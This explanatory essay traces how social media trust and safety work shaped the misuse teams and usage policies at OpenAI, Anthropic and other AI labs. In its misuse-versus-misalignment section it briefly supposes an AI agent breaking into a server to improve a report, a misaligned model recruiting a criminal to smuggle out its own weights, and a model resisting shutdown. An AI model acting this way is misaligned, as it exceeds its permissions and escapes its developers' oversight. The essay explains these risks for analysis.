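# How social media trust and safety shaped the misuse teams of frontier AI labs

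## Trust and safety on internet platforms, and the two kinds of safety team at AI labs

Trust and safety teams at internet companies write rules for users, detect violations and act on them. Social networks, online marketplaces and dating apps all have some version of these teams. The companies that build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have similar teams to stop people from using those models for harm. The name varies by company and year, but "safeguards team" is now common. Many of their people, rules, tools and working habits came from internet platforms. These teams work alongside a second kind of safety team, the alignment team, which studies whether the models themselves pursue the goals their developers intend.

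The auction site eBay was an early adopter of the term "trust and safety", according to *Introduction to Trust & Safety*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA). "Trust" meant users' trust in one another and in the company, and "safety" meant keeping users safe. Guarna (2026), in *From the virtual community to "Trust and Safety"*, uses internal eBay documents to identify two rival ideas behind the company's trust and safety department. The founder, Pierre Omidyar, wanted users to police one another. Meg Whitman, who ran the company as it grew into a public corporation, wanted a centrally regulated "well-lit marketplace". Trust and safety reconciled the two by presenting company control as protection of users, and other platforms then adopted the approach.

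Content moderators, who spend their days reviewing posts, are a minority of trust and safety professionals. The rest work in policy, engineering, law, product and research. Shulruff and Menking (2026) stress this in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, which draws on interviews with 47 professionals, mostly managers and directors.

### One post through the working cycle

TSPA's *Trust & Safety Curriculum Overview*, the field's own syllabus, covers topics from policy through moderation and appeals to metrics and transparency reports. One Instagram post shows how these parts connect and where they don't.

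In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted a picture on Instagram to raise awareness of breast cancer. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of them with visible female nipples. The Community Standards of Facebook (now Meta), which owns Instagram, banned uncovered female nipples but made an exception for health contexts, explicitly including breast cancer awareness. Instagram's own shorter guidelines left that exception out, and the company had not told users which text took precedence.

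A classifier, a model that labels content as belonging to a category or not, flagged the post while checking photographs for nudity. It missed the words "Breast Cancer", printed on the image in Portuguese, and the system removed the post. A person would ordinarily review a doubtful case before the company acted, but here the whole process was automatic. The system took no action against the account, though a company can suspend or close accounts for repeated or more serious violations.

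The user appealed, but Facebook was short of reviewers because of the pandemic and had said that it could not always offer appeals. The user then went to the Oversight Board, which Facebook had set up and funded to rule on such disputes. According to the Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, Facebook learned of its mistake only because the Board chose the case. Facebook restored the post in December, well after the awareness month had ended, and then argued that the Board should drop the case as moot. The Board refused and overturned the removal.

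Companies also publish figures on enforcement. For the nudity rule, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* covers prevalence (an estimate of how much of what people view breaks the rule), the amount of content Meta acted on, the share it found before anyone reported it, and the numbers of appeals and restorations. The edition for the first half of 2026 reports that nudity prevalence on Facebook fell from about 0.10% to about 0.07%, which Meta credits to large language models. It also puts "enforcement precision", Meta's measure of over-enforcement, at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. If precision has its usual meaning, roughly one enforcement action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. A few months earlier, Meta had said that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Both figures can be true, but the second makes mistakes seem much rarer because it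 counts all posts, most of which are never moderated.

The last step is revision. The Board issued its recommendations in January 2021, and by July the company had improved the software's ability to read breast cancer context in text. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* (2025) reports that in one 30-day period of 2023, the improved software sent 2,500 more posts to human review instead of removing them. Yet in the autumn of 2024 Meta wrongly took down at least fifteen more breast cancer posts, and restored them only after the Board raised them. The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) points to two of the Board's earlier recommendations. Meta had declined to guarantee human review for nudity appeals, and in the Board's view it had never addressed the request for a regular audit of automated removals, which would have had it look for errors that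 nobody had complained about yet.

### Posts and networks

The Brazilian case is content moderation, the work of deciding which individual posts are allowed and removing or limiting the rest. Platform integrity work counters abuse of a service as a system, such as fake accounts, spam and covert influence campaigns.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives figures on nudity and violent images. It also describes how Meta took down 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centres during 2025, and an Iranian network that posed as independent commentators. Some of the network's accounts were invented "creators", including fake political scientists, and others existed to amplify them. The accounts criticised Israel and US foreign policy, which a real person could do without breaking a rule. They broke the rules by misrepresenting who was speaking, and an investigator can establish that only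 by looking across many accounts at once.

The volumes are large too. In a report on its disinformation commitments in Europe, Meta (2026) says it acted against 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025, and estimates that fake accounts still made up about 5% of daily users.

### Rise and retreat

The early teams were tiny and made up standards as they went. In 2006 YouTube's reviewers, known as the SQUAD, asked "Can I share this video with my family?" and took the most controversial decisions to the founders, according to Type Investigations (2016). Around 2009 Twitter had one or two people working on spam, impersonation and copyright, according to a Tech Policy Press podcast. Dave Willner started at Facebook in 2008 helping users reset their passwords, then joined the original team of moderators and wrote the company's first systematic content policies. He later became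 OpenAI's first head of trust and safety, according to *Dave Willner*, a short biography from Stanford.

TSPA's *The Evolution of Trust & Safety* describes early proactive efforts aimed at abuse that disrupted the service for everyone, such as accounts that spammers created in bulk. Proactive work on hate speech and disinformation came later.

A series of public crises followed. Russian operatives used fake accounts to reach American voters around the 2016 election. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020) records that major advertisers pulled out of YouTube in 2017 over hateful videos, which forced the company to change its moderation. Facebook had to answer for its part in the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. Large companies responded by adding policy staff, specialists in particular kinds of abuse, moderators in more languages and automated detection. In these cases, the pressure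 came from journalists, advertisers and politicians after the harm had occurred.

By 2021 and 2022, the field had the outward signs of a profession. Two former Facebook employees founded the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit for "integrity workers", and TSPA held its first TrustCon conference. *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety* (Jackson, 2025) calls this short period the field's "day in the sun". Elon Musk bought Twitter in late 2022 and cut its trust and safety staff, and layoffs at other companies followed. Republican politicians, notably Representative Jim Jordan, accused platforms of censoring conservatives and pursued them through hearings, lawsuits and legislation. Jackson thinks there was little evidence for the accusation but that the campaign worked. In January 2025, Meta loosened its hate speech rules and dropped fact-checking commitments.

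Many in the field had argued that moderation pays for itself because advertisers avoid appearing beside offensive content. The 2017 YouTube boycott supports this argument more than later events at X (formerly Twitter) do. X's revenue fell after the cuts, but by mid-2025 Jackson saw some evidence of advertisers returning. Meta's share price hit a record after its rollback, though share prices reflect much besides moderation.

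TikTok cut trust and safety jobs in July 2026 for the second year running (*TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*, The Straits Times, 2026). In 2025, the US State Department announced that it would deny visas to people who had worked in fields such as fact-checking, content moderation, and trust and safety. Techdirt's *Rubio Wanted To Ban 'Censors' From Entering The US* (2026) criticises this policy as itself a form of censorship. A federal judge blocked the policy on July 14, 2026 because it likely violated the First Amendment (Raymond, *US judge blocks Trump administration's visa limits for social media researchers*, Reuters, 2026).

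### Did the field become a compliance exercise?

Some critics say trust and safety has declined into compliance work. Keller (2024), in *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform*, argues that moderation is becoming a "compliance function" that auditors check much as they check banks. The main law involved is the European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022, which requires large platforms to assess their risks and submit to audits. In Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025), the journalist Casey Newton grants that the law has clear benefits but thinks it helped turn an idealistic effort into "a dull compliance regime". The law professors Danielle Citron and Ari Waldman similarly argue that compliance staff look for ways to satisfy the law, which is different from making a platform safer and leaves room for creative avoidance.

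Jackson (2025), in *Is Trust & Safety Dead, or Just Evolving?*, doubts that too much compliance is the problem. People blame the field's decline for harms such as nonconsensual nudity and violent hate speech, but to Jackson these look like the work of companies that fear no consequences. Jackson also credits social pressure and the threat of regulation with many of the field's achievements.

Jackson's account is more convincing, at least for the American companies. Trust and safety teams also began with less idealism than the story of their decline assumes. According to TSPA's own history, many started partly to comply with laws such as the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which is why some still sit close to the legal department. Interview studies disagree about motives. Denyer Willis concluded from 64 interviews that trust and safety staff mainly protect their companies, while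 Shulruff and Menking heard mostly about protecting users. The people in both studies were describing their own jobs, so neither study establishes what a department does when the company's interests conflict with those of its users.

In 2025, trust and safety workers told Platformer that their jobs were mostly unchanged, and that new laws had pushed their companies into work on child safety, including age checks and systems to detect grooming. Meta, meanwhile, gave up hate speech rules and fact-checking, which were voluntary in the United States. Legal backing seems to have helped a line of work survive, but it did not guarantee survival. X dropped the vendor it had used to detect child sexual abuse material, and NBC then found the site flooded with posts advertising such material.

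### Misuse and misalignment

Abuse on a social network nearly always starts with a person, but harm from an AI model can also start with the model itself. Misuse is harm that a person intends or causes by using a model against the rules. Misalignment is harmful behaviour that comes from the model's own learned tendencies rather than a user's intent.

An AI agent, a model that can operate a computer by itself, might break into a company's server and copy the customer list. This is misuse if a thief told it to. It is misalignment if an honest user asked for a market report and the agent broke in because the data would improve the report, although its developer had trained it to stay out of other people's systems. The server's logs might look identical in both cases. The lab can close the thief's account, but banning the honest user would achieve nothing because every other copy of the model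 has the same tendency.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, distinguishes misuse from misalignment by whether the adversary is the user or the AI. Its definition of misalignment is narrower than the one above, since the system must in some sense know that it is acting against the developer's intent. If an agent running a power grid overloads a line without knowing that the line needs maintenance, the paper classes this as a mistake. The paper also notes that the categories overlap. For example, a misaligned model might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up the model.

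Progress on alignment can make misuse worse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) raises the concern that alignment techniques could produce a system that is good at following human instructions but does not robustly resist bad ones. Such a system is more useful to someone who wants to misuse it than an unreliable one would be.

A safeguards team prevents, detects and responds to misuse. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a team that writes the usage policy (the published rules on what customers may do with its models), tests models before release, runs classifiers on live conversations, and warns or bans accounts. Most of this would be familiar to trust and safety staff at a platform, including the split between content and integrity. The team also condenses many separate interactions into summaries, so that staff can spot an automated influence campaign whose individual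 requests look harmless. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, its investigators try to work out who is behind the abuse before cutting off access. Other parts of the job have no close platform equivalent. The team can influence what the model writes by advising the people who train it on what it should refuse, whereas a platform moderator acts on what users have already written.

An alignment team studies whether models pursue what their developers intend, and how to make them do so. For Shah and colleagues, this means better ways for humans to judge a model's work, training that still works in unfamiliar situations, and a second line of defence that treats the model as an untrusted insider. Much of this research concerns behaviour that has not yet caused harm outside a laboratory. In its list of voluntary commitments, Anthropic assigns tests on specific policy topics to its Safeguards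 team and points to its Alignment Science team's blog for research on potential future risks. The two kinds of team share some tools, especially monitoring.

Child safety, election integrity, spam and influence operations were all platform concerns before any lab had a usage policy, and they appear again in Anthropic's description of its safeguards work. This overlap is weak evidence that labs inherited these concerns from platforms, because labs have reasons to address them whatever their staff's background. US law requires a company that learns of child sexual abuse material on its service to report it, a scandal can drive away customers, and abuse by users leaves records that are easier to find than a hidden tendency in a model. Anthropic's safeguards team also tests whether models help with biological and nuclear weapons, which owes little to social media. It is therefore unclear how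 much of safeguards teams' work is explained by the function's origins and how much any lab would have taken up anyway.

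## How the labs built their misuse teams and whom they hired

OpenAI was trying to limit the misuse of its models three years before it had a head of trust and safety. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable English, and held back the largest version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released bigger versions in stages and published the full model that November. The company's policy researchers, who studied the social effects of AI, took part in the release. In 2025 one of them, Miles Brundage, accused OpenAI of using a new blog post about safety to rewrite the history of the launch, Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*.

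Anyone who downloaded GPT-2 could run it on their own computer, where OpenAI could not see what they did with it. GPT-3, released in June 2020, stayed on OpenAI's servers. Customers used it through an API, which let their software send text to the model and get text back. Every request passed through OpenAI's servers, so the company could inspect it, refuse it or cut the customer off. In this respect, OpenAI had started to resemble an internet platform.

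Some of OpenAI's first controls had little to do with social media. GPT-3 began as a private beta, and OpenAI reviewed what customers proposed to do with it. This was closer to an app store vetting software before people can install it than to Facebook, where users can post without prior approval. In *A.I. Policy at OpenAI*, a SuperDataScience podcast interview, Brundage describes how the policy research team worked on the launches of GPT-3, the image generator DALL-E and the programming model Codex. The team tried to work out how people might cause harm with each model, deliberately or by accident. Its framework began with publishing usage guidelines and building systems to enforce them. Trust and safety work starts with the same two steps, and OpenAI's researchers were working on them before anyone at the company had a trust and safety title.

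Steven Adler joined OpenAI soon after the GPT-3 API launched and worked on product safety, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*. In 2021 his team discovered that users were prompting GPT-3 for erotic and sometimes disturbing material. Adler later told WIRED that this made up "an uncomfortable amount" of the traffic, in an interview that GMX's *Former OpenAI product safety lead concerned about ChatGPT introducing erotic content* summarises. Social media platforms had dealt with sexual content for many years, but OpenAI had no head of trust and safety when it faced the same problem.

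### OpenAI's first head of trust and safety

Dave Willner left Facebook in 2013, consulted for start-ups, and in 2015 joined the home-rental company Airbnb, where he built the community policy team. According to his Stanford biography, he left Airbnb in 2021 and started at OpenAI as a consultant. He became its head of trust and safety in February 2022, according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV.

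OpenAI hired Willner, a platform veteran, nine months before it released ChatGPT. It did not yet have a mass consumer product, but it had paying customers and had already had trouble with sexual content. The timing fits the idea that a moderation problem came first and platform expertise followed, but it does not show why OpenAI chose Willner instead of, say, promoting someone already doing the work.

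Platform workers soon treated AI as part of their own field. In 2023 Willner appeared on *What Does the Trust & Safety Team at OpenAI do?*, a podcast episode from the Integrity Institute, an association of integrity workers. The episode's introduction adds AI to the list of products that integrity teams cover. The other guest was Todor Markov, an applied safety researcher at OpenAI, so even in this setting the company presented misuse as a problem for researchers as well as policy people.

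Willner stepped down in July 2023 and stayed on as an adviser. TheWrap's *OpenAI's Head of Trust and Safety Steps Down for Advisory Role* quotes his explanation that he could no longer combine such an intense job with raising young children. The US Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI at the time, partly over false information from ChatGPT, but his farewell post did not mention the investigation. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, ran the team in the interim. OpenAI told The Verge that it was looking for a "technically-skilled lead" to focus on designing and building systems for safe use. That description seems to fit an engineer better than someone with Willner's policy background.

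### What happened to the team in December 2023

OpenAI did not fill the post. In December 2023, Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that the company appeared to have quietly abandoned the search (*OpenAI Overhauls Content Moderation Efforts as Elections Loom*). Their report came a few weeks after OpenAI's board fired and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. The trust and safety team had been responsible for keeping OpenAI's products from producing disinformation, hate speech and other harmful content, and worries about disinformation were growing ahead of the 2024 elections.

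The Verge summarised the story as *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* and named three groups that were taking over:

- Safety Systems, for the safe deployment of models
- Preparedness, for safety assessments of foundation models (large general-purpose models)
- Superalignment, for aligning AI that surpasses human intelligence

The word "split" is misleading because OpenAI had announced Superalignment in early July 2023, before Willner left, and Preparedness in October, so neither can have been formed from a team that the company broke up in December. Superalignment's subject also had little to do with hate speech and election disinformation. Most of Willner's former responsibilities could only have gone to Safety Systems, which concentrated on risks after a model's release, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter.

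According to the same article, the Preparedness team scored each model in several categories of danger, from low to critical, once after training and again after developers had tried to reduce the risks. In the autonomy category, a critical score meant that a model could resist attempts to shut it down. Other categories, such as cybersecurity, mainly covered what people might do with the model. The team therefore assessed misuse and something close to misalignment on the same scale. OpenAI had divided its safety work roughly by how advanced the models were, from products already in use to machines more intelligent than people, rather than between misuse and misalignment.

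OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024 after both of the team's leaders left (The Next Web, *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*).

Trust and safety roles remained at lower levels of OpenAI. The company advertised for trust and safety analysts in its Support organisation, which also looks after customers' experience of the products. It later advertised there for experienced trust and safety or "content integrity" operators who could investigate complex cases and apply the usage policy to them. OpenAI also has an Intelligence and Investigations team, which tracks organised abusers.

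During the court battle between Elon Musk and Altman, OpenAI board member Zico Kolter described how the company divides its safety work, according to The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*. Safety Systems handles guardrails and evaluations, a model policy team writes the Model Spec (OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave), and separate groups handle preparedness, alignment and investigations. A platform's head of trust and safety would usually oversee everything from writing a rule to applying it in individual cases. OpenAI now splits that work among at least four groups: model policy, Safety Systems, trust and safety operations, and investigations.

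In July 2026 OpenAI moved its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, left the company. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote in a memo seen by Zeff of WIRED that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety harder to coordinate. Critics argued that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product.

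The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had shut down Preparedness at the end of July and moved its areas of work, including biological and cyber risk, to senior staff in other teams. OpenAI denied this and said it had changed only the team's leadership, according to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*. The Next Web repeated the original report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* and later added a note that the matter was in dispute.

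After Willner, OpenAI chose the leaders of Safety Systems from its own research and safety staff. Lilian Weng, a researcher, ran the team until 2024. Her successor, Heidecke, had joined OpenAI in 2021 as an AI safety analyst and worked on model alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities as well as misuse. OpenAI still valued platform experience, as its job notices and its investigators' careers show, but the person in charge no longer had that background.

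### Anthropic's change of name

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, kept most of its misuse work together and renamed it. Its early, undated page *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes a team that enforced the company's acceptable use policy. Automated rules took action when a customer's violations crossed a threshold. Staff reviewed a queue of edge cases and audited the classifiers for mistakes.

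Anthropic renamed its Trust and Safety team sometime after January 9, 2024, when it was still recruiting under that name, according to its *Trust and Safety Enforcement Lead* (2024). By February 27, 2025, the "Safeguards Team" was enforcing the usage policy, according to Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). Vinay Rao probably ran the team under both names. The Org's *Vinay Rao*, a weak source because the site compiles career profiles, lists him as becoming Anthropic's head of trust and safety in September 2023. A later biography, Tech Policy Press' *Vinay Rao*, gives his former title as head of Safeguards.

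Anthropic continued to look for people with platform experience after the name changed. The 2024 post required at least eight years' experience, which could be in trust and safety, business operations, management consulting or customer support. A later notice, for an *Enforcement Operations Lead*, more specifically asks for at least five years in trust and safety operations, the management of content moderation programmes or a related field. Apart from its references to AI, the notice is much like one YouTube might publish, with duties that include supervising outside moderation firms, handling copyright enforcement and user reports, and producing figures for regulators.

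Other parts of Safeguards would be unusual at YouTube. In 2025 Anthropic announced a Safeguards Research Team of machine learning researchers, which works alongside the larger Safeguards organisation. They study how to make models resist jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), how to automate the search for such weaknesses, and how to monitor for both misuse and misalignment. By August 2025 Anthropic described Safeguards as a mix of experts in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. "Trust and safety" would have been a narrow name for this range of work, although Anthropic may have changed the name for another reason.

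### Companies that already had a department

OpenAI and Anthropic started as research companies and had to find people who knew how to run a trust and safety operation. Google and Meta already employed thousands of such people, so when they released chatbots, they could extend existing departments to the new product. For example, Google's threat intelligence investigators, who had tracked government-backed hackers for years, now also report on how such groups use Gemini, Google's AI model.

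This kind of inheritance is hard to see in career histories, because someone who moves from YouTube abuse to Gemini abuse stays at the same employer. Counting hires from other companies would therefore show the most platform influence at the labs that had the least of it when they began.

xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded in 2023, released its chatbot, Grok, before it owned a social media platform. In March 2025 it bought X, along with the platform's rules, moderators and enforcement records. Musk had cut X's trust and safety staff more than two years earlier. Common ownership alone does not show how much of X's experience reaches the people who handle misuse of Grok.

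### Writing the rules and applying them

The public careers of people at OpenAI and Anthropic give a better idea of what moved from platforms to labs. Willner's skill was writing rules that large numbers of reviewers could apply consistently. At Airbnb he was also responsible for quality and training in the Trust team, work that shows whether reviewers understand the rules as their author meant them. He has since co-founded Zentropi, the company behind a small language model that classifies content, according to Harvard's profile of Willner. The model is promoted as accurate and "steerable", meaning that customers can adjust what it looks for. This work still involves getting a reviewer to follow a written policy, though the reviewer is now a model.

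Colleen Mearn had experience putting trust and safety rules into practice. At YouTube she led policy and enforcement on dangerous content, medical misinformation and which videos could earn money. She then ran trust and safety operations at Clubhouse, a live audio app, where she built the policies, moderation procedures, transparency reporting and plans for legal compliance. The McCourt School of Public Policy's *Colleen Reding Mearn* lists her as head of Safeguards Enforcement and Operations at Anthropic. A lab with a fast-growing product needs someone who has set up these procedures before. Her work at Clubhouse is the closer precedent, because YouTube already had most of them.

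Ryn Linthicum, who has a master's degree in clinical psychology, led TikTok's global policy team for mental health before becoming head of user well-being policy at Anthropic. The Anthropic team covers child safety, mental health, human trafficking and adult content, according to ASU+GSV Summit's *Ryn Linthicum*. This grouping is familiar from social media platforms, although a large platform might have a separate policy group for each subject. At Anthropic, the job also covers how the model should respond to someone who mentions suicide.

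### Fraud and payments

Experience in fraud prevention may suit an AI lab at least as well as experience in content policy, which gets most of the attention in accounts of trust and safety. Vinay Rao trained as an engineer and worked on semiconductor modelling and oil field research before moving into safety. He then led teams working on advertising abuse and webspam (pages designed to trick search engines) at Google, and on safety systems at Airbnb and the payments company Stripe. At YouTube he ran analytics, detection and compliance reporting. He came to Anthropic able to build systems that find abuse among huge numbers of ordinary transactions, and to measure how well they work. He is now chief technology officer of ROOST, which builds open-source tools for safety teams.

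A payments company judges customers by the age of their account, the card attached to it, sudden changes in activity and links to other accounts, and rarely by what they write. A lab can use the same signals to detect someone who opens a hundred accounts to get around a ban, even if each account's prompts look innocent.

When a thief uses a stolen card, the cardholder usually complains, so the payments company learns which payments were fraudulent and can correct its system. A lab that refuses to write a phishing email seldom finds out whether the user was a criminal or someone preparing a training exercise for colleagues. People who move from payments to AI therefore know how to tune a detector but have much less reliable information to tune it with.

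Anthropic continues to recruit from trust and safety. *Safeguards Policy Analyst, Fraud & Scams*, a job notice online in May 2026, is aimed at trust and safety professionals with a background in fraud, scams or financial crime. Experience at a financial institution or in checks against money laundering is a plus. The post is on a team called Integrity & Authenticity, a name that would also suit a team at a social media company. The analyst writes the fraud policy and the guidelines behind the classifiers, and helps decide how many false alarms to accept in order to catch more scams.

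Jacob Klein has worked on both fraud and the investigation of organised adversaries. As a threat intelligence manager at Google, he designed the company's approach to countering violent extremism. He then built the trust and safety organisation at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, including its investigations, data science, operations and product policy teams. He now heads threat intelligence at Anthropic, according to RSA Conference's *Jacob Klein*. He brought experience in turning findings about adversaries into changes to a product's defences. His team investigates real misuse and also attacks Anthropic's own safeguards to find ways around them.

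### Researchers of influence operations

Ben Nimmo began his career outside the technology industry. He studied medieval languages and literature, worked as a travel writer and journalist, and first encountered Russian influence operations in the Baltic states in the early 2000s. He co-founded the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, and became the first head of investigations at Graphika, a company that analyses online networks. He then spent three years at Meta, where he was global lead for threat intelligence, and joined OpenAI in 2024.

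In OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), a recorded conversation, Nimmo says that he had no technical background and had to work out from first principles what a Twitter bot was. He then wrote guides for people who knew as little as he had. In an investigation around 2019, fake accounts had started using AI-generated faces, so investigators could no longer identify a stolen photograph by searching for the person in it. After about a week of alarm, they noticed that the eyes were in the same position in every picture, whichever way the face was turned, and a colleague built a tool to find such pictures automatically. Nimmo brought to OpenAI this ability to find the patterns that expose a network, along with a long familiarity with the networks themselves.

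That familiarity was useful because the same operators turned up among OpenAI's users. Many of the influence operations that the company banned had been running websites or social media accounts for years and had added ChatGPT to their routine. Nimmo calls this evolution rather than revolution. This continuity complicates the case for inheritance from social media, because OpenAI would have needed someone who understood these operations even if none of its staff had worked at a platform. The hire may still have influenced what OpenAI found, because an investigator with a decade's experience of Russian and Chinese propaganda will probably recognise it sooner than a kind of abuse that has no history on social media.

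### Expertise from contractors and intelligence agencies

Labs also get specialist knowledge from outside partners. Anthropic works with experts in terrorism and radicalisation, who help test its policies against difficult prompts. It also works with ThroughLine, a New Zealand company that specialises in online crisis support, on how Claude should respond to users who mention self-harm.

By April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had hired ThroughLine to direct users in crisis to a network of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries. The company was considering a move into counter-extremism, and Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026) reported that it was developing a tool for people who show signs of violent extremism. The tool would probably combine a specially trained chatbot with referrals to mental health services. ThroughLine was discussing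 guidance with the Christchurch Call, an initiative against online extremism that began after the 2019 terrorist attack in New Zealand.

In the first version of the story, ChatGPT users "will be directed" to this support. Kaye's later version changed this to "could be directed in the future", which is more accurate because ThroughLine's founder had set no date. The founder, Elliot Taylor, a former youth worker, worried that a chatbot that simply ends a conversation about a crisis may leave the person without help. His proposal is closer to social work than to removing posts or banning accounts. It is also a contractor's project, so it does not show that the labs recruited counter-extremism specialists in 2026. Klein and Mearn did bring such experience in-house. Mearn had been an FBI analyst working on counterterrorism, including the financing of the Somali group al-Shabaab, before she went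 to YouTube.

Other recruits from the security services do not work on misuse teams. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. Constantin (2026) explains in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that both companies are trying to protect themselves from foreign spies. A count of former intelligence officers at AI labs would therefore overstate the number who investigate customers.

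### How much the known careers can show

The misuse teams at OpenAI and Anthropic drew on four lines of work. Content policy supplied people who could write rules and organise their enforcement. Fraud and payments work supplied methods for spotting suspicious accounts, and research on influence operations supplied investigators. The fourth was AI policy research. OpenAI already had AI policy researchers when people from the other fields arrived, and they had produced usage guidelines and reviewed customers' plans before Willner joined. One person often had more than one of these backgrounds. Klein had two, and Rao is hard to assign to one because he spent years at YouTube and Stripe.

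The six people with platform careers were selected for those careers, so it would be circular to conclude from them that misuse teams consist of platform veterans. A list that began with Brundage, Adler, Weng, Heidecke and the Safeguards Research Team would give the opposite impression. The six are also known names rather than a representative sample, and most of them are or were senior enough to appear in conference programmes, where speakers' biographies lead with famous employers. Working out what proportion of staff came from platforms, and whether it is rising, would require the previous employers of everyone on these teams, including the engineers and analysts who never speak at conferences.

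## From community standards to usage policies

Social media platforms and AI labs both publish their rules for users. Platforms usually call them community standards or guidelines, and labs call them usage policies. Comparing these texts gives firmer evidence of the platforms' influence on labs than a few individual careers do.

### The parts of a rule

A platform rule typically has a category, a definition, examples, exceptions, a severity scale and a sanction. In the Brazilian breast cancer case, the category was nudity, the definition included uncovered female nipples, the exception was for health contexts and the sanction was removal.

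Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the same parts. Its definition of deceptive campaigns covers fake people, accounts or news outlets that mislead others about who is behind a message or how many people agree with it, and the examples include fake reviews and bots that pretend to be human. A neighbouring rule on impersonation has an exception for clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction. Sanctions range from a warning to losing access altogether. Anthropic does not publish a scale that matches violations to penalties, so severity is the hardest part to find, but the policy does single out child sexual abuse material, which Anthropic reports to the authorities.

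Some of the wording in usage policies comes straight from social media. Anthropic bans tools for "coordinated inauthentic behavior", a phrase that Facebook popularised in the late 2010s when it announced the removal of covert networks. Anthropic added a section on such activity in response to misuse by its own customers. According to its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and invented news sites. Anthropic already prohibited this, but the new section brought together restrictions that had been scattered across its sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation.

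### A self-harm rule on Facebook and in a chatbot

Much of Facebook's rule on self-harm protects people other than the author of a post. In 2019 the company stopped allowing graphic pictures of self-injury, even from people seeking support, because the pictures might affect others who saw them. It put pictures of healed scars behind a warning screen. Users could still write about their own experiences and recovery.

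Anthropic prohibits using its products to "promote, facilitate, or glamorize suicide or self-harm". Its examples are asking for methods, instructions, or ways to hide self-harm from others. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) cover the same subject in half a line, then add separate protections for minors, such as a ban on exposing them to graphic self-harm content. The category and the words "promote" and "glamorize" have carried over from platforms almost unchanged, although those words make most sense when content has an audience.

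Appel (2024), in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, points out that a social network connects users to one another, whereas a chatbot is itself the user's conversation partner. The chatbot's answer usually has no other audience, so the harm depends mainly on what the user does with it. A question about the dangers of a medicine could come from a nurse, a novelist, a worried parent or someone in crisis. Facebook's moderators can often see from a post whether an exception applies, but a lab may have only the user's word for why they are asking.

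Sanctions are a poor response to a suicidal person who asks about methods, though Anthropic's rule, read literally, makes that person a violator. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) argues that it may be reasonable to hold someone responsible for generating self-harm material to spread it maliciously, but not a vulnerable person who turns to a model for help. Banning that person would protect no one, so what matters is how the model replies. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says ChatGPT should avoid facilitating harm, try to calm the situation, show local crisis services and encourage the user to contact a professional or someone they trust. In the most serious cases, it should direct them to emergency help.

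The reply also makes the company's own product a speaker, which changes harassment rules even more. On a platform, harassment normally involves one user attacking another. A chatbot user might also ask for help writing threats to a former partner, which both labs forbid. But the model might also insult the user, and a usage policy cannot prevent this because it binds only customers. OpenAI addresses this in the Model Spec, under which the model should not be abusive by default but a user can override this by asking for a "roast", as OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains. The exception is easier to justify in a private chat, where only the person who asked for the insults reads them.

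Since November 2026, Anthropic has also prohibited sustained and needless cruelty towards its models, as it considers whether AI systems might have interests that matter morally. This is a harassment rule in which the possible victim is the model. Like other harassment rules, it has exceptions, which cover ordinary frustration, pushback and research on models, and a sanction, which is that Claude may end extreme conversations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026).

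Labs also sell their models to businesses that build products for their own users. Anthropic's policy applies to everyone from the developer of an app to the person using it. If a start-up uses Claude in a mental health app that recommends treatment, a qualified person must review each recommendation before it reaches the patient, and the start-up must tell the patient that AI helped produce it. Anthropic depends on the start-up to meet both requirements. The model may receive very little information about the patient, and may not even be able to determine whether there is one. OpenAI (2025) acknowledged in an earlier version of the Model Spec that a model in another company's software cannot determine whether a separate end user exists.

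Finally, some information is dangerous regardless of how someone asks for it. Platform rules mostly concern what a post expresses or depicts, although YouTube and others have long banned some dangerous instructions. A model can go further than a video by answering follow-up questions and adapting instructions to the user's equipment. Anthropic's weapons rule therefore covers technical help, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, even if the user doesn't praise violence or threaten anyone.

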